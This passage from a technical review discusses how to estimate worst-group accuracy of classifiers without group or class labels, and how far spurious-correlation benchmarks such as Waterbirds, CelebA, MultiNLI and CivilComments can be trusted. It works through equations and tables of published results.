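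Those who consider the trade-off inherent still have a sound argument. Waterbirds is easy because its makers used identifiable photographs of known species, but doctors and moderators face many cases that no network can read with certainty. As long as some cases remain unclear and the attribute is informative about them, the most accurate rule on average will use the attribute, and any rule that protects the minority groups will lose some average accuracy. Better features reduce this loss but may not eliminate it. However, the argument doesn't establish how large the loss must be, and published losses can be far above the minimum. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues on CelebA, Just Train Twice gives up 7.5 points of average accuracy, while group DRO gives up 2.7 and does better on the worst group.

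## Estimating worst-group accuracy without labels

Anyone who tunes a model for its worst group, whether by moving a cutoff or by choosing a training method, first has to measure accuracy on that group. This takes examples with a known class and a known spurious attribute. Research on doing without these labels deals with three different gaps:

- No class labels on the test data. A finished model receives new inputs, and its users want to know how many it gets right.
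- No group labels on the validation data. A developer knows the classes but not the attribute, and has to choose settings or a stopping point.
- No group labels on the training data. This rules out group DRO but not Just Train Twice.

Class labels on the test data are the hardest labels to do without, because one then has to estimate accuracy itself. When the validation data has class labels but no group labels, one only has to rank candidate models, and a rule can rank them well even if its estimates of their accuracy are far off.

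Groups are defined partly by class, so unlabeled examples can't be sorted into groups. For example, even with the background of every photograph known, there is no label to show which of the birds on land are waterbirds. Methods for unlabeled data therefore estimate accuracy on a whole set, such as all birds on land. These estimates would be unnecessary if new data differed from the old only in its mix of groups, because each group's accuracy would be the same as on group-labeled validation data.

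### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate accuracy from agreement, the share of examples on which two models give the same prediction. They found that where accuracy on shifted data is close to a linear function of accuracy on familiar data, the same is true of agreement. For neural networks, the two lines also have nearly the same slope and intercept. On CIFAR-10.1, the accuracy line has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, and the agreement line has 0.857 and −0.205. This gives a way to predict accuracy:

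1. For every pair of models, measure agreement on familiar data and on the unlabeled shifted data.
2. Fit a line to these points on the probit scale.
3. Put each model's accuracy on labeled familiar data into the equation of that line. The result is its estimated accuracy on the shifted data.

For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line predicts 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1, and the accuracy line gives 87.9%.

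A refined version also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the shifted data. For each pair, with a as the slope of the agreement line and all quantities on the probit scale,

mean shifted accuracy = shifted agreement + a × (mean familiar accuracy − familiar agreement)

With three or more models, one can solve these equations for each model's shifted accuracy. The mean error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points on eight shifts with a strong linear trend, and about 5 points on the tumor images of Camelyon17 and on wildlife photographs, where the trend is weak. Agreement also has a weak trend on those two datasets, and users can measure it without labels, so they can tell that they should distrust the estimate.

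Liang and colleagues compared agreement with accuracy on their six datasets, using 500 random pairs of models for each. On the three datasets without a spurious correlation, the two curves nearly coincide. On the other three, including Waterbirds, both curves form crescents, but the one for agreement lies above the one for accuracy. Using agreement to predict accuracy would therefore systematically overestimate it. They attribute this to the models relying on the same shortcut and so making the same mistakes.

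An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two models classify 100 minority examples with two possible labels. Both are wrong on the same 50 examples, and each is wrong on 10 more that the other gets right. Each model's accuracy is therefore 40%, but they agree on 80% of the examples, the 50 that both get wrong and the 30 that both get right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%.

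In general, if two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and share errors on a fraction c of the examples, then with two labels

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2c

When both models have error rate e, their agreement equals their accuracy only if they share exactly half of their errors (c = e/2). In the example, they share 50 of 60 errors. If the same two models had 95% accuracy and 95% agreement on familiar data, an agreement line through that point would predict 80% accuracy on the minority examples, twice their true accuracy.

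Liang and colleagues plot smoothed curves without running the full procedure of Baek and colleagues, so the size of the error on Waterbirds is unknown. Their minority subpopulation is all birds on land, so the gap may well be larger for waterbirds on land alone. A careful user might notice the problem, since agreement visibly follows a crescent rather than a line. But a collection of only strong networks would cover just the rising part of the curve, which could look straight.

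### Confidence

Other methods need only one model and use its confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it predicts. The simplest method estimates accuracy as the average confidence on the unlabeled data. This works if the model is calibrated on that data, but calibrating a model on familiar data does not usually make it calibrated on shifted data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a confidence threshold instead. They set it on labeled familiar data so that the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new examples above the threshold. For example, if a model has 97% accuracy on familiar data, 3% of familiar examples fall below the threshold. If 12% of new examples fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

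The error of this estimate has a simple form:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share wrong but above the threshold − share right but below it

The threshold was chosen so that the two shares cancel on familiar data. On minority examples, a model that relies on a shortcut makes more confident mistakes, so the shares may no longer cancel. The two-feature example from the theory section shows the size of the imbalance. In the table, the noise is s = 1, and the threshold is set on data with 95% majority examples and then applied to the minority groups. A larger angle means more reliance on the spurious feature, and accuracies are in percent.

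| Angle | True minority accuracy | Estimated minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| 30° | 83.7 | 88.4 |
| 45° | 63.8 | 76.1 |
| 60° | 38.2 | 68.8 |

The estimate is most wrong for the classifiers that rely most on the shortcut, which are the ones a user most needs to identify.

Garg and colleagues, however, analyze a similar model in which the thresholded estimate stays exact no matter how much the spurious correlation changes. In their model, the core feature always identifies the label and is spread evenly over a range, and the spurious feature has only two values. A classifier that uses both features in the expected direction then gets every majority example right with confidence above the threshold. All errors and low-confidence predictions come from the minority groups, so the threshold fits those groups whatever their share of the data. With normally distributed noise,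 some majority examples also fall below the threshold, and it no longer fits the minority groups. Even in Garg and colleagues' model, the method overestimates accuracy if the core feature has a narrower range in the new data.

Of the four benchmarks, Garg and colleagues tested CivilComments. The table gives the mean absolute error, in percentage points, of three estimates after calibration on familiar data. It includes two other datasets for comparison. "Agreement" is the raw agreement, without a fitted line, between two networks that differ only in the randomness of training.

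| Estimate | CivilComments | FMoW satellite images | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 11.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| Agreement | 16.7 | 5.7 | 17.9 |
| Thresholded confidence | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

The thresholded estimate is the most accurate of the three on all three datasets, but it is clearly less accurate on CivilComments than on the other two. The CivilComments errors are for accuracy on whole sets of comments, and they could be larger for a single group, such as toxic comments that mention Christians. The published errors are also unsigned, so they do not show whether the estimates were too high.

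A small experiment on Waterbirds suggests that confidence misses part of a network's reliance on the background. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) found that accuracy was 93.2% when waterbirds were moved from one water background to another, but 40.6% when the same birds were moved to a land background. Mansouri then tried to predict which of the correctly classified birds the network would get wrong after the move to land. Adding measures of the background signal to several measures of confidence and loss raised the AUC of these predictions by only 0.015.

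No method can avoid such failures on every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the shift or the classifier, unlabeled data determines accuracy only if it also determines the correct label probabilities for every input. Suppose two classes overlap and the new data contains more inputs typical of the first class. That class may have become more common, or the mix of inputs may have changed while each input's label probabilities stayed the same. The unlabeled data is the same in both cases, but a classifier's accuracy can differ.

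### Choosing a model by its accuracy on each class

A developer with class labels on the validation data can at least measure accuracy on each class. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group test accuracy each rule lost relative to the best stopping point.

| Stop at the | CelebA | CivilComments | Mean of six datasets |
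|---|---|---|---|
| highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| highest label-balanced average | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| smallest difference between classes | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| highest AUC | 12.2 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy works well here even though it is a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy itself. Accuracy on a class is a weighted mean of the accuracies of its groups, so worst-class accuracy cannot be lower than worst-group accuracy and can be far higher. The next table shows worst-class accuracy calculated from the group accuracies that Liu and colleagues published for standard training, with groups weighted by the even split of backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set and by the training proportions for the other two benchmarks.

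| Benchmark | Worst class | Accuracy | Worst group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird | 84.5% | waterbird on land | 72.6% |
| CelebA | blond | 86.7% | blond, male | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | 79.8% | neutral, negation | 67.9% |

On CelebA the gap is almost 40 points, but the worst group belongs to the worst class. Labeling more people as blond raises both worst-class and worst-group accuracy, so worst-class accuracy can still identify a good stopping point. On MultiNLI, the worst class is contradiction, but the worst group is neutral pairs with a negation word. Predicting "contradiction" more often would raise worst-class accuracy, at least at first, but would probably lower accuracy on that group.

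Much of the advantage of worst-class accuracy over overall accuracy seems to come from rare classes and not from shortcuts. The loss from choosing by overall accuracy is largest on two medical datasets with imbalanced classes, at 30.9 and 19.9 points. On MetaShift, which Yang and colleagues classify as having a spurious correlation but no class imbalance, the loss is only 1.9 points, compared with 1.5 for worst-class accuracy. The table covers only the choice of stopping point, so it does not include what a method such as group DRO loses without group labels for training.

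Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, propose stopping when the classes have the most similar accuracies. For C classes, their measure is the mean difference over all pairs:

class difference = (sum over all pairs i < j of |accuracy on class i − accuracy on class j|) / (C(C − 1)/2)

Li and colleagues use class difference with BAM, a variant of Just Train Twice. BAM gives every training example its own adjustable number for each class and adds these numbers to the network's scores. The numbers can fit the examples that break the shortcut, so the network relies on the shortcut even more. It then misclassifies more of the minority examples, and BAM repeats the misclassified examples in a second stage while continuing to train the same network. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for models chosen with group labels or by class difference.

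| Benchmark | BAM, group labels | BAM, class difference | Just Train Twice, group labels | Just Train Twice, class difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.2 | 89.1 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 83.5 | 80.1 | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| MultiNLI | 71.2 | 70.8 | 68.1 | 66.5 |
| CivilComments | 79.3 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 77.7 |

The rule loses at most 3.4 points. This probably understates how much accuracy is lost without group labels, because Li and colleagues reused settings, such as the batch size and learning rate, that Liu and colleagues had tuned with group labels for Just Train Twice.

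Li and colleagues prove that if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than some amount, the class difference can't exceed that amount either. But a small class difference doesn't guarantee that the groups have similar accuracy. A Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background gets half of each class right on the balanced validation set, so its class difference and worst-group accuracy are both zero. Its worst-class accuracy of 50% would reveal the problem. But if the validation set had the same mix of groups as the training set, the classifier would get 95% of each class right and score well under both rules. These rules therefore succeed on Waterbirds partly because the validation set has far more minority examples than the training data.

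### Inferring the groups

Another approach is to infer the groups and calculate a worst-group score from them. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, train a linear layer to predict the label from the frozen features of a pretrained network. They assume that this deliberately simple classifier will rely on the spurious attribute, so they group the validation examples by true label and by the classifier's prediction. For example, a landbird that it classifies as a waterbird probably has water behind it, so it goes into the inferred group for landbirds on water. They then use the lowest accuracy on any inferred group, in place of worst-group accuracy, to choose settings and a stopping point.

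The method also uses these predictions to train the final network. Suppose 95% of the images that the simple classifier classifies as waterbirds are waterbirds. For every image classified this way, the method adds log 0.95 to the final network's score for "waterbird" and log 0.05 to its score for "landbird" during training. These additions already account for the shortcut, so learning it does little to reduce the network's training loss. The method leaves them out when the finished network makes predictions.

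Without group labels, this approach reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, with average accuracies of 91.5% and 93.9%. The CelebA worst-group accuracy, which has a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs, is 2.4 points below the original group DRO score.

The inferred groups are useful only if the simple classifier errs on examples where the spurious attribute points to the wrong label. If it fits the training set completely, its predictions nearly match the true labels, and the validation score becomes ordinary accuracy on data like the training set. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 with image distortions as the spurious attribute. Across many settings, the correlation between the validation score and group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 when the simple classifier was a linear layer on self-supervised features, and 0.69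 when they trained the classifier's whole network on the labels.

Inferring groups also fails if some combinations of label and attribute never occur in the data. In photographs of colored objects where each shape appeared in only some colors, the inferred attribute was much less useful than the true one. The method still did better than standard training there, and Tsirigotis and colleagues credit pretraining for the improvement. If the validation set also lacks these combinations, it cannot measure accuracy on them, even with group labels.

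*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) infers groups from the mistakes a network makes early in training. After one to three epochs, the method marks each training example as easy if the network classified it correctly and as hard if not. It then trains the network to predict both the class and this mark, for example "hard landbird". On Waterbirds, 82% of the landbirds on water ended up in the "hard landbird" category.

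They also calculate what share of the early errors should be minority examples. If the background matches the label in 95% of images and the early network's prediction follows the background in 98%, then 72% of its errors are minority examples. The share can be much lower in real early networks, and was about 46% in the Waterbirds error set of Just Train Twice.

The estimate of worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any predicted category of validation examples. The table compares this estimate with true worst-group test accuracy for networks with one easy/hard split. The rank correlation measures how well the estimate orders the checkpoints during training, including any from a possible second split.

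| Dataset | Rank correlation | Estimate on validation data | True worst-group accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| Colored digits | 0.90 | 79.2% | 72.3% |
| Digits with few 8s | 0.43 | 78.1% | 94.4% |

The estimate ranks the checkpoints well on three of the four datasets, but its values are 6 to 16 points too low or too high. This is partly because it measures precision rather than group accuracy. All examples in a predicted category receive the same class label, so the accuracy in that category is the precision of those predictions. Precision for "blond" is low when few people are blond, which may explain the low estimate on CelebA. Yang and colleagues found that worst-case precision falls as worst-group accuracy rises across models, so the estimate may be better suited to choosing a checkpoint within one run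 than to comparing training methods.

Inferred groups fail in another way on the digits with few 8s. Standard training already reaches 93.9% worst-group accuracy, so the early network classifies many of the rare 8s correctly. These count as easy, so the hard category no longer corresponds to the minority group. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues also warn that the estimate can fall faster than true worst-group accuracy during training, which would stop the procedure too early, and that severe class imbalance could make both problems worse.

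Labeling a small sample is often better. If a model's accuracy on a group is 80%, an estimate from 100 labeled examples of that group has a standard error of 4 points, which is smaller than most of the errors in the table above. But this requires knowing which attribute to label, and finding 100 examples of a rare group can mean checking thousands of inputs.

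## How far the benchmarks themselves can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence on worst-group and average accuracy comes from a handful of datasets, and a result on one often doesn't hold on another. For example, sampling each group equally often raises worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds but slightly lowers it on MultiNLI. The datasets differ in how strongly the spurious attribute correlates with the label, how rare the groups are, and how reliable the labels are.

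### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) uses the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published for many training methods to calculate how well scores on each pair of datasets correlate. If the same methods did well on every dataset, the correlations would be close to 1. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA correlate only mildly, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ correlate negatively. Last-layer retraining is the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The standard deviation across methods is about 6 points on both Waterbirds and NICO++, so the negative correlation is not due to all methods scoring alike on one of them.

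First place on Waterbirds is unreliable, though. When Bell and colleagues retrained the methods, LISA, which trains on blends of selected pairs of examples, came first with 87.0%, followed by reweighting at 86.7%, resampling at 85.6% and group DRO at 84.8%. With 642 test images in each of the two waterbird groups, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of these four could easily be due to chance. The negative correlation with NICO++ is harder to dismiss because it is based on all the methods.

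NICO++ has 60 classes and six kinds of surroundings, and some of the 360 combinations have no training images. Its validation set has only about 24 images per combination, which probably hurts last-layer retraining, since that method needs an equal number from every group. *NICO++* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that it has more change in the appearance of the images than the other datasets compared, but less change in how the images relate to their labels, which is the kind of change that occurs when a shortcut stops working. *OoD Bench* (2022) found that methods that do well under one of two kinds of shift are limited under the other.

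### Three criteria for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark should meet three criteria:

- Standard training fails on it. They measure this by the standard deviation of a standard model's accuracy across groups.
- It separates methods. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- It agrees with similar benchmarks and disagrees with dissimilar ones.

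The third criterion needs a measure of similarity. They train one model with standard training and another with each group weighted equally, then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

K = log (probability under the reweighted model / probability under the standard model)

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. In tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, strengthening the correlation or adding noise to the birds raised K, and adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it. This gives K an advantage over measures based only on counts, which stay the same even if the background is pure noise.

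A benchmark's score on the third criterion is how fast its agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference in K grows. The table includes two datasets that Bell and colleagues built as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes, but its attribute, the continent each photograph comes from, is too hard to detect for a model to use it as a shortcut.

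| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
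| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs in nine classes, meets none of the criteria. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two but not the third. Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments meet all three.

The third criterion is the weakest part of this scheme. Waterbirds and Citybirds contain the same birds and have the same K, so each probably raises the other's score. The results for text are even more doubtful. Bell and colleagues leave CivilComments out of a later test because, they say, a K from a ResNet is not comparable with one from BERT. But the study has only two text datasets, so their scores on the third criterion must depend on comparing K values from BERT with those from ResNets.

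MultiNLI's negative K is better evidence against the dataset, because it compares two BERT models. It shows that equal group weights did not help the worst group. The cause may be reweighting as much as the dataset, since group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 11 points in the original experiments. Bell and colleagues also calculated K with group DRO and found a correlation of 0.97 with the first version across all datasets, but MultiNLI could still be an exception.

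### Their advice on choosing a benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend that someone with a new dataset calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. Choosing a method by its average score instead would favor group DRO if the average includes all the benchmarks, but resampling if it includes only the valid ones.

They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new one. Resampling beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, with a mean advantage of 0.7 points. The closest-benchmark rule gave or tied for the best result on five of eight datasets, but it averaged 0.5 points worse than resampling across those eight because it lost 7.7 points on MetaShift. These results give modest support for dropping invalid benchmarks and less for matching by K. Calculating K also requires group labels, which many users do not have.

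Bell and colleagues object to CelebA for a different reason. They argue that researchers should stop using it as a benchmark because its annotators assigned every person one of two genders by appearance, which reinforces harmful views of gender.

### Four datasets with different problems

Yang and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by splitting a classifier's prediction into three factors. If x is the input, y the label, c the core features and a the attribute, then

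P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to stay the same in new data. The second is the influence of the attribute, and the third is how common the label is. A spurious correlation distorts the second factor by making an attribute value much more common with one label than it is overall. Attribute imbalance also distorts the second factor, because one value is much rarer than another. Class imbalance distorts the third. A dataset can have several of these problems at once.

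One way to measure the link between attribute and label is mutual information:

I(Y; A) = sum over all y and a of P(y, a) × log [P(y, a) / (P(y) P(a))]

Dividing the mutual information between the label and the attribute by the entropy of the label gives the share of uncertainty about the label that disappears once the attribute is known. The table lists this share, calculated from the training counts, next to the problems that Yang and colleagues assign to each dataset. The last column uses the ratio in their definition of a spurious correlation, ignoring the core features. For example, it shows how much more common water backgrounds are among waterbirds than among all birds.

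| Benchmark | Problems, according to Yang and colleagues | Uncertainty removed | Frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69% | 3.7 |
| CelebA | spurious correlation, class imbalance | 14% | 1.6 |
| MultiNLI | attribute imbalance | 2.7% | 2.3 |
| CivilComments | attribute and class imbalance | 2.4% | 1.5 |

The mutual information between attribute and label is low in the two text datasets, which fits the classification, but CelebA's value is much closer to theirs than to that of Waterbirds. The frequency ratio is higher for MultiNLI than for CelebA, because negation words are more than twice as common in contradictions as in the whole dataset. The two measures disagree because a negation word is strong evidence of a contradiction, but few sentence pairs contain one.

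Ranking the benchmarks by K gives yet another order, with CelebA first and CivilComments well above MultiNLI. One likely reason is that weighting the groups equally also balances the labels, which helps the worst groups of CelebA and CivilComments whether or not the model relies less on the attribute. K rose as Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in CelebA, so reliance on the attribute matters there too, but CelebA's K of 2.39 probably combines both effects.

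### What the text benchmarks can test

The text benchmarks are a fair test of the practical claim that higher average accuracy brings higher worst-group accuracy. A developer who picks the model with the best average accuracy wants to know whether it also works for the worst group, whatever makes that group difficult. If worst-group accuracy fell as average accuracy rose on CivilComments, the claim would be false there even if no shortcut were involved.

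The benchmarks are a poor test of whether better models avoid shortcuts. A model is most likely to trade worst-group accuracy for a higher average when the shortcut adds a lot to the average. On Waterbirds, knowing only the background raises the accuracy of the best guess from 76.8% to 95.0%. On MultiNLI, knowing only whether there is a negation word raises it from 33.4% to 38.1%, and a model that understands the sentences has little left to gain from the word. The rising trend among the eleven MultiNLI models therefore shows that better language models also handle rare kinds of sentence pairs better, but it is weak evidence that they would resist a more useful shortcut.

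However, MultiNLI contains a shortcut. The standard BERT model is 14 points less accurate on neutral pairs with a negation word than on those without one. Measuring how this gap changes as average accuracy rises would test reliance on the shortcut more directly than worst-group accuracy does, because both groups have the same label.

CivilComments is harder to interpret. Identity mentions are weak predictors of toxicity, but Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that researchers found spurious correlations in the dataset using their own test. Yang and colleagues classify only the link between identity and toxicity, so the dataset could still contain other shortcuts, such as particular words or writing styles.

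### Label errors in Waterbirds

Waterbirds has some wrong labels, as LaBonte and colleagues point out, and researchers normally report results on the uncorrected version. The best scores roughly limit how common isolated errors can be. A network that classifies the birds correctly will be marked wrong wherever the label is wrong, and the retrained ConvNext is marked wrong on at most 2.8% of the images in any group. This limit does not cover a species that is mislabeled throughout, because a network can learn that mistake from the training set and repeat it on the test set.

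Even a few label errors can matter for worst-group accuracy. Twenty mislabeled images would be 0.9% of a landbird group in the test set but 3.1% of a waterbird group, which is more than the difference between the four leading methods above. Such errors probably lower accuracy most for waterbirds on land. If a landbird on land is mislabeled "waterbird", both the bird and the background indicate "landbird", so almost any network will predict "landbird" and be scored as wrong.

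Memorized label errors could also cause part of a falling trend across models on Waterbirds, as in the experiments of Sanyal and colleagues. They note that a shortcut can make this more likely by overshadowing the core features. The effect is probably small, because only a few percent of the labels are wrong.

### More groups and more classes

Joshi and colleagues trained over 5,000 models with eight methods on five image datasets to test more complex cases than those in the four benchmarks. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars (two classes, eight groups), their own SpuCoAnimals (four classes, eight groups), and SpuCoSun (four classes, 16 groups).

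They found that all the methods had more trouble closing the gap between average and worst-group accuracy when there were more groups. With the same number of groups, more classes made it harder to raise worst-group accuracy while keeping a high average. Across methods, the two accuracies then had a strong negative correlation. On the version of SpuCoSun with the slower shortcut, the results in percent include:

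| Method | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.0 | 29.3 | 66.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 88.8 | 55.8 | 33.0 |
| SSA | 83.9 | 68.7 | 15.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 79.9 | 67.3 | 12.6 |
| Group balancing | 79.1 | 69.9 | 9.2 |

SSA uses group labels in the validation data to infer the groups in the training data. Its worst-group accuracy comes within about a point of group balancing's, and its average accuracy is much higher, so even here part of the loss in average accuracy depends on the method. Last-layer retraining leaves a gap of 12.6 points between average and worst-group accuracy, compared with 1.3 on Waterbirds and 3.0 on CelebA in the original experiments.

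Sampling error accounts for some of the growth in the gap. If all groups were equally difficult and each measured accuracy had a standard error of 2 points, the lowest would fall below the average by about 2.1 points with four groups and 3.5 with 16. The gaps in the table are far larger. A bigger problem is that the datasets also differ in their images, in the strength of the correlation and in how easy the shortcut is to learn, so the comparison does not show how much of the wider gap comes from the number of groups or classes. Still, it shows that small losses in average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA are a poor guide to harder problems.

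### Validation sets with few minority examples

Joshi and colleagues also found that poor settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points, even within carefully chosen ranges. Finding good settings depends on the validation data, and the Waterbirds validation set has an unusually high share of minority examples.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, removed this advantage. They used small image datasets with a very strong spurious correlation and kept the correlation in the validation data, as would be likely in medicine. They compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of a model's predictions. The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds training images altered just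 enough to change the model's answer, improved the models most consistently.

The validation data had so few minority examples that choosing models and settings became unreliable. Suppose the validation set has two examples of a minority group, and two models have true accuracies of 60% and 90% on that group. If their errors are independent, the better model scores higher only 55% of the time. They tie 38% of the time, and the worse model scores higher the remaining 7%. Trying more settings makes the problem worse, because among 16 models with a true accuracy of 60%, at least one would almost certainly get both examples right.

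Waterbirds has the same weakness when its validation set is small enough. A twentieth of the validation images, which was too little for Just Train Twice, would include only about seven waterbirds on land. Published scores on the full benchmark therefore show what a method can do with validation data that few users have.

Delzer and Bender also tested the methods with group labels inferred by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. This worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. Their group DRO results are not directly comparable with the original results, because they applied group DRO to a network that had already learned the shortcut instead of training with it from the start.

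### Whether a straight line is a warning sign

The criticisms so far concern benchmarks with known groups. In their paper on misspecified benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues criticize the datasets behind "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which accuracy on shifted data rises steadily with accuracy on familiar data. This pattern is surprising if shortcuts are common and harmful, and so is the finding that standard training often gives the best accuracy on shifted data. They argue that both results occur because most of these datasets contain no shift that would lower a model's accuracy for using a shortcut.

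Stanford HAI explains that a benchmark is misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted data. In a well-specified benchmark, using the spurious correlations must lower accuracy on the shifted data. The two-feature model from the theory section gives an idea of how large the shift must be. With s = 1, the classifier at 20 degrees, which has about the best familiar accuracy, gets 99.2% of majority examples and 91.4% of minority examples right, while one that ignores the spurious feature gets 97.7% of both. The first classifier is more accurate overall until minority examples make up about 19% of the test data. It would still score higher on a test set with 10% minority examples, twice the share in the training data, but lower on one with 50%, the share in the Waterbirds test set.

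Salaudeen and colleagues proved that accuracy on the line disappears on a well-specified benchmark. They then examined datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show it. They recommend prioritizing benchmarks that don't, and looking for events that break correlations naturally, such as a pandemic. They also advise against averaging results over datasets, which can hide results from the few that test shortcuts. If they are right, the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found are little evidence of how models behave when a shortcut fails.

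Waterbirds gives the best reason to doubt that a linear trend between average and worst-group accuracy is a warning sign about a benchmark. Its test set heavily penalizes reliance on the background, yet worst-group accuracy rose with average accuracy across the 78 networks studied by Izmailov and colleagues, with an R-squared of 0.9. On a version of the same dataset, the 500 models studied by Liang and colleagues followed a curve instead. Someone who judged the benchmark by its trend could reject it after the first study and keep it after the second. Salaudeen and colleagues could answer that an R-squared of 0.9, with a flat stretch among the weaker networks, is far from the near-perfect lines on CIFAR-10. But then the verdict on a benchmark depends on how close to linear the trend must be to count against it, and on which models one includes.

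Other datasets show the same dependence on the choice of models. Teney and colleagues cite a large earlier study that never found a trade-off between the two accuracies, then report one accuracy falling as the other rises on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. The absence of a linear trend is also ambiguous, because Sanyal and colleagues showed that noisy labels and irrelevant features can break it. Bell and colleagues use K as a more direct check, comparing a model that uses the shortcut with one trained not to, but this requires group labels.

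Researchers who keep only benchmarks on which the trend fails also risk circular reasoning, because those benchmarks cannot show how often it fails in practice. Shifts that leave shortcuts intact may be common, in which case average accuracy would be a good guide more often than the selected benchmarks suggest.

Rejecting every dataset on which accuracy on shifted data rises with in-distribution accuracy would discard useful tests. Salaudeen and colleagues later found subsets of such datasets where accuracy on shifted data falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. These subsets sometimes contained more than half of the shifted examples, which is a reason to report results for separate parts of the data.
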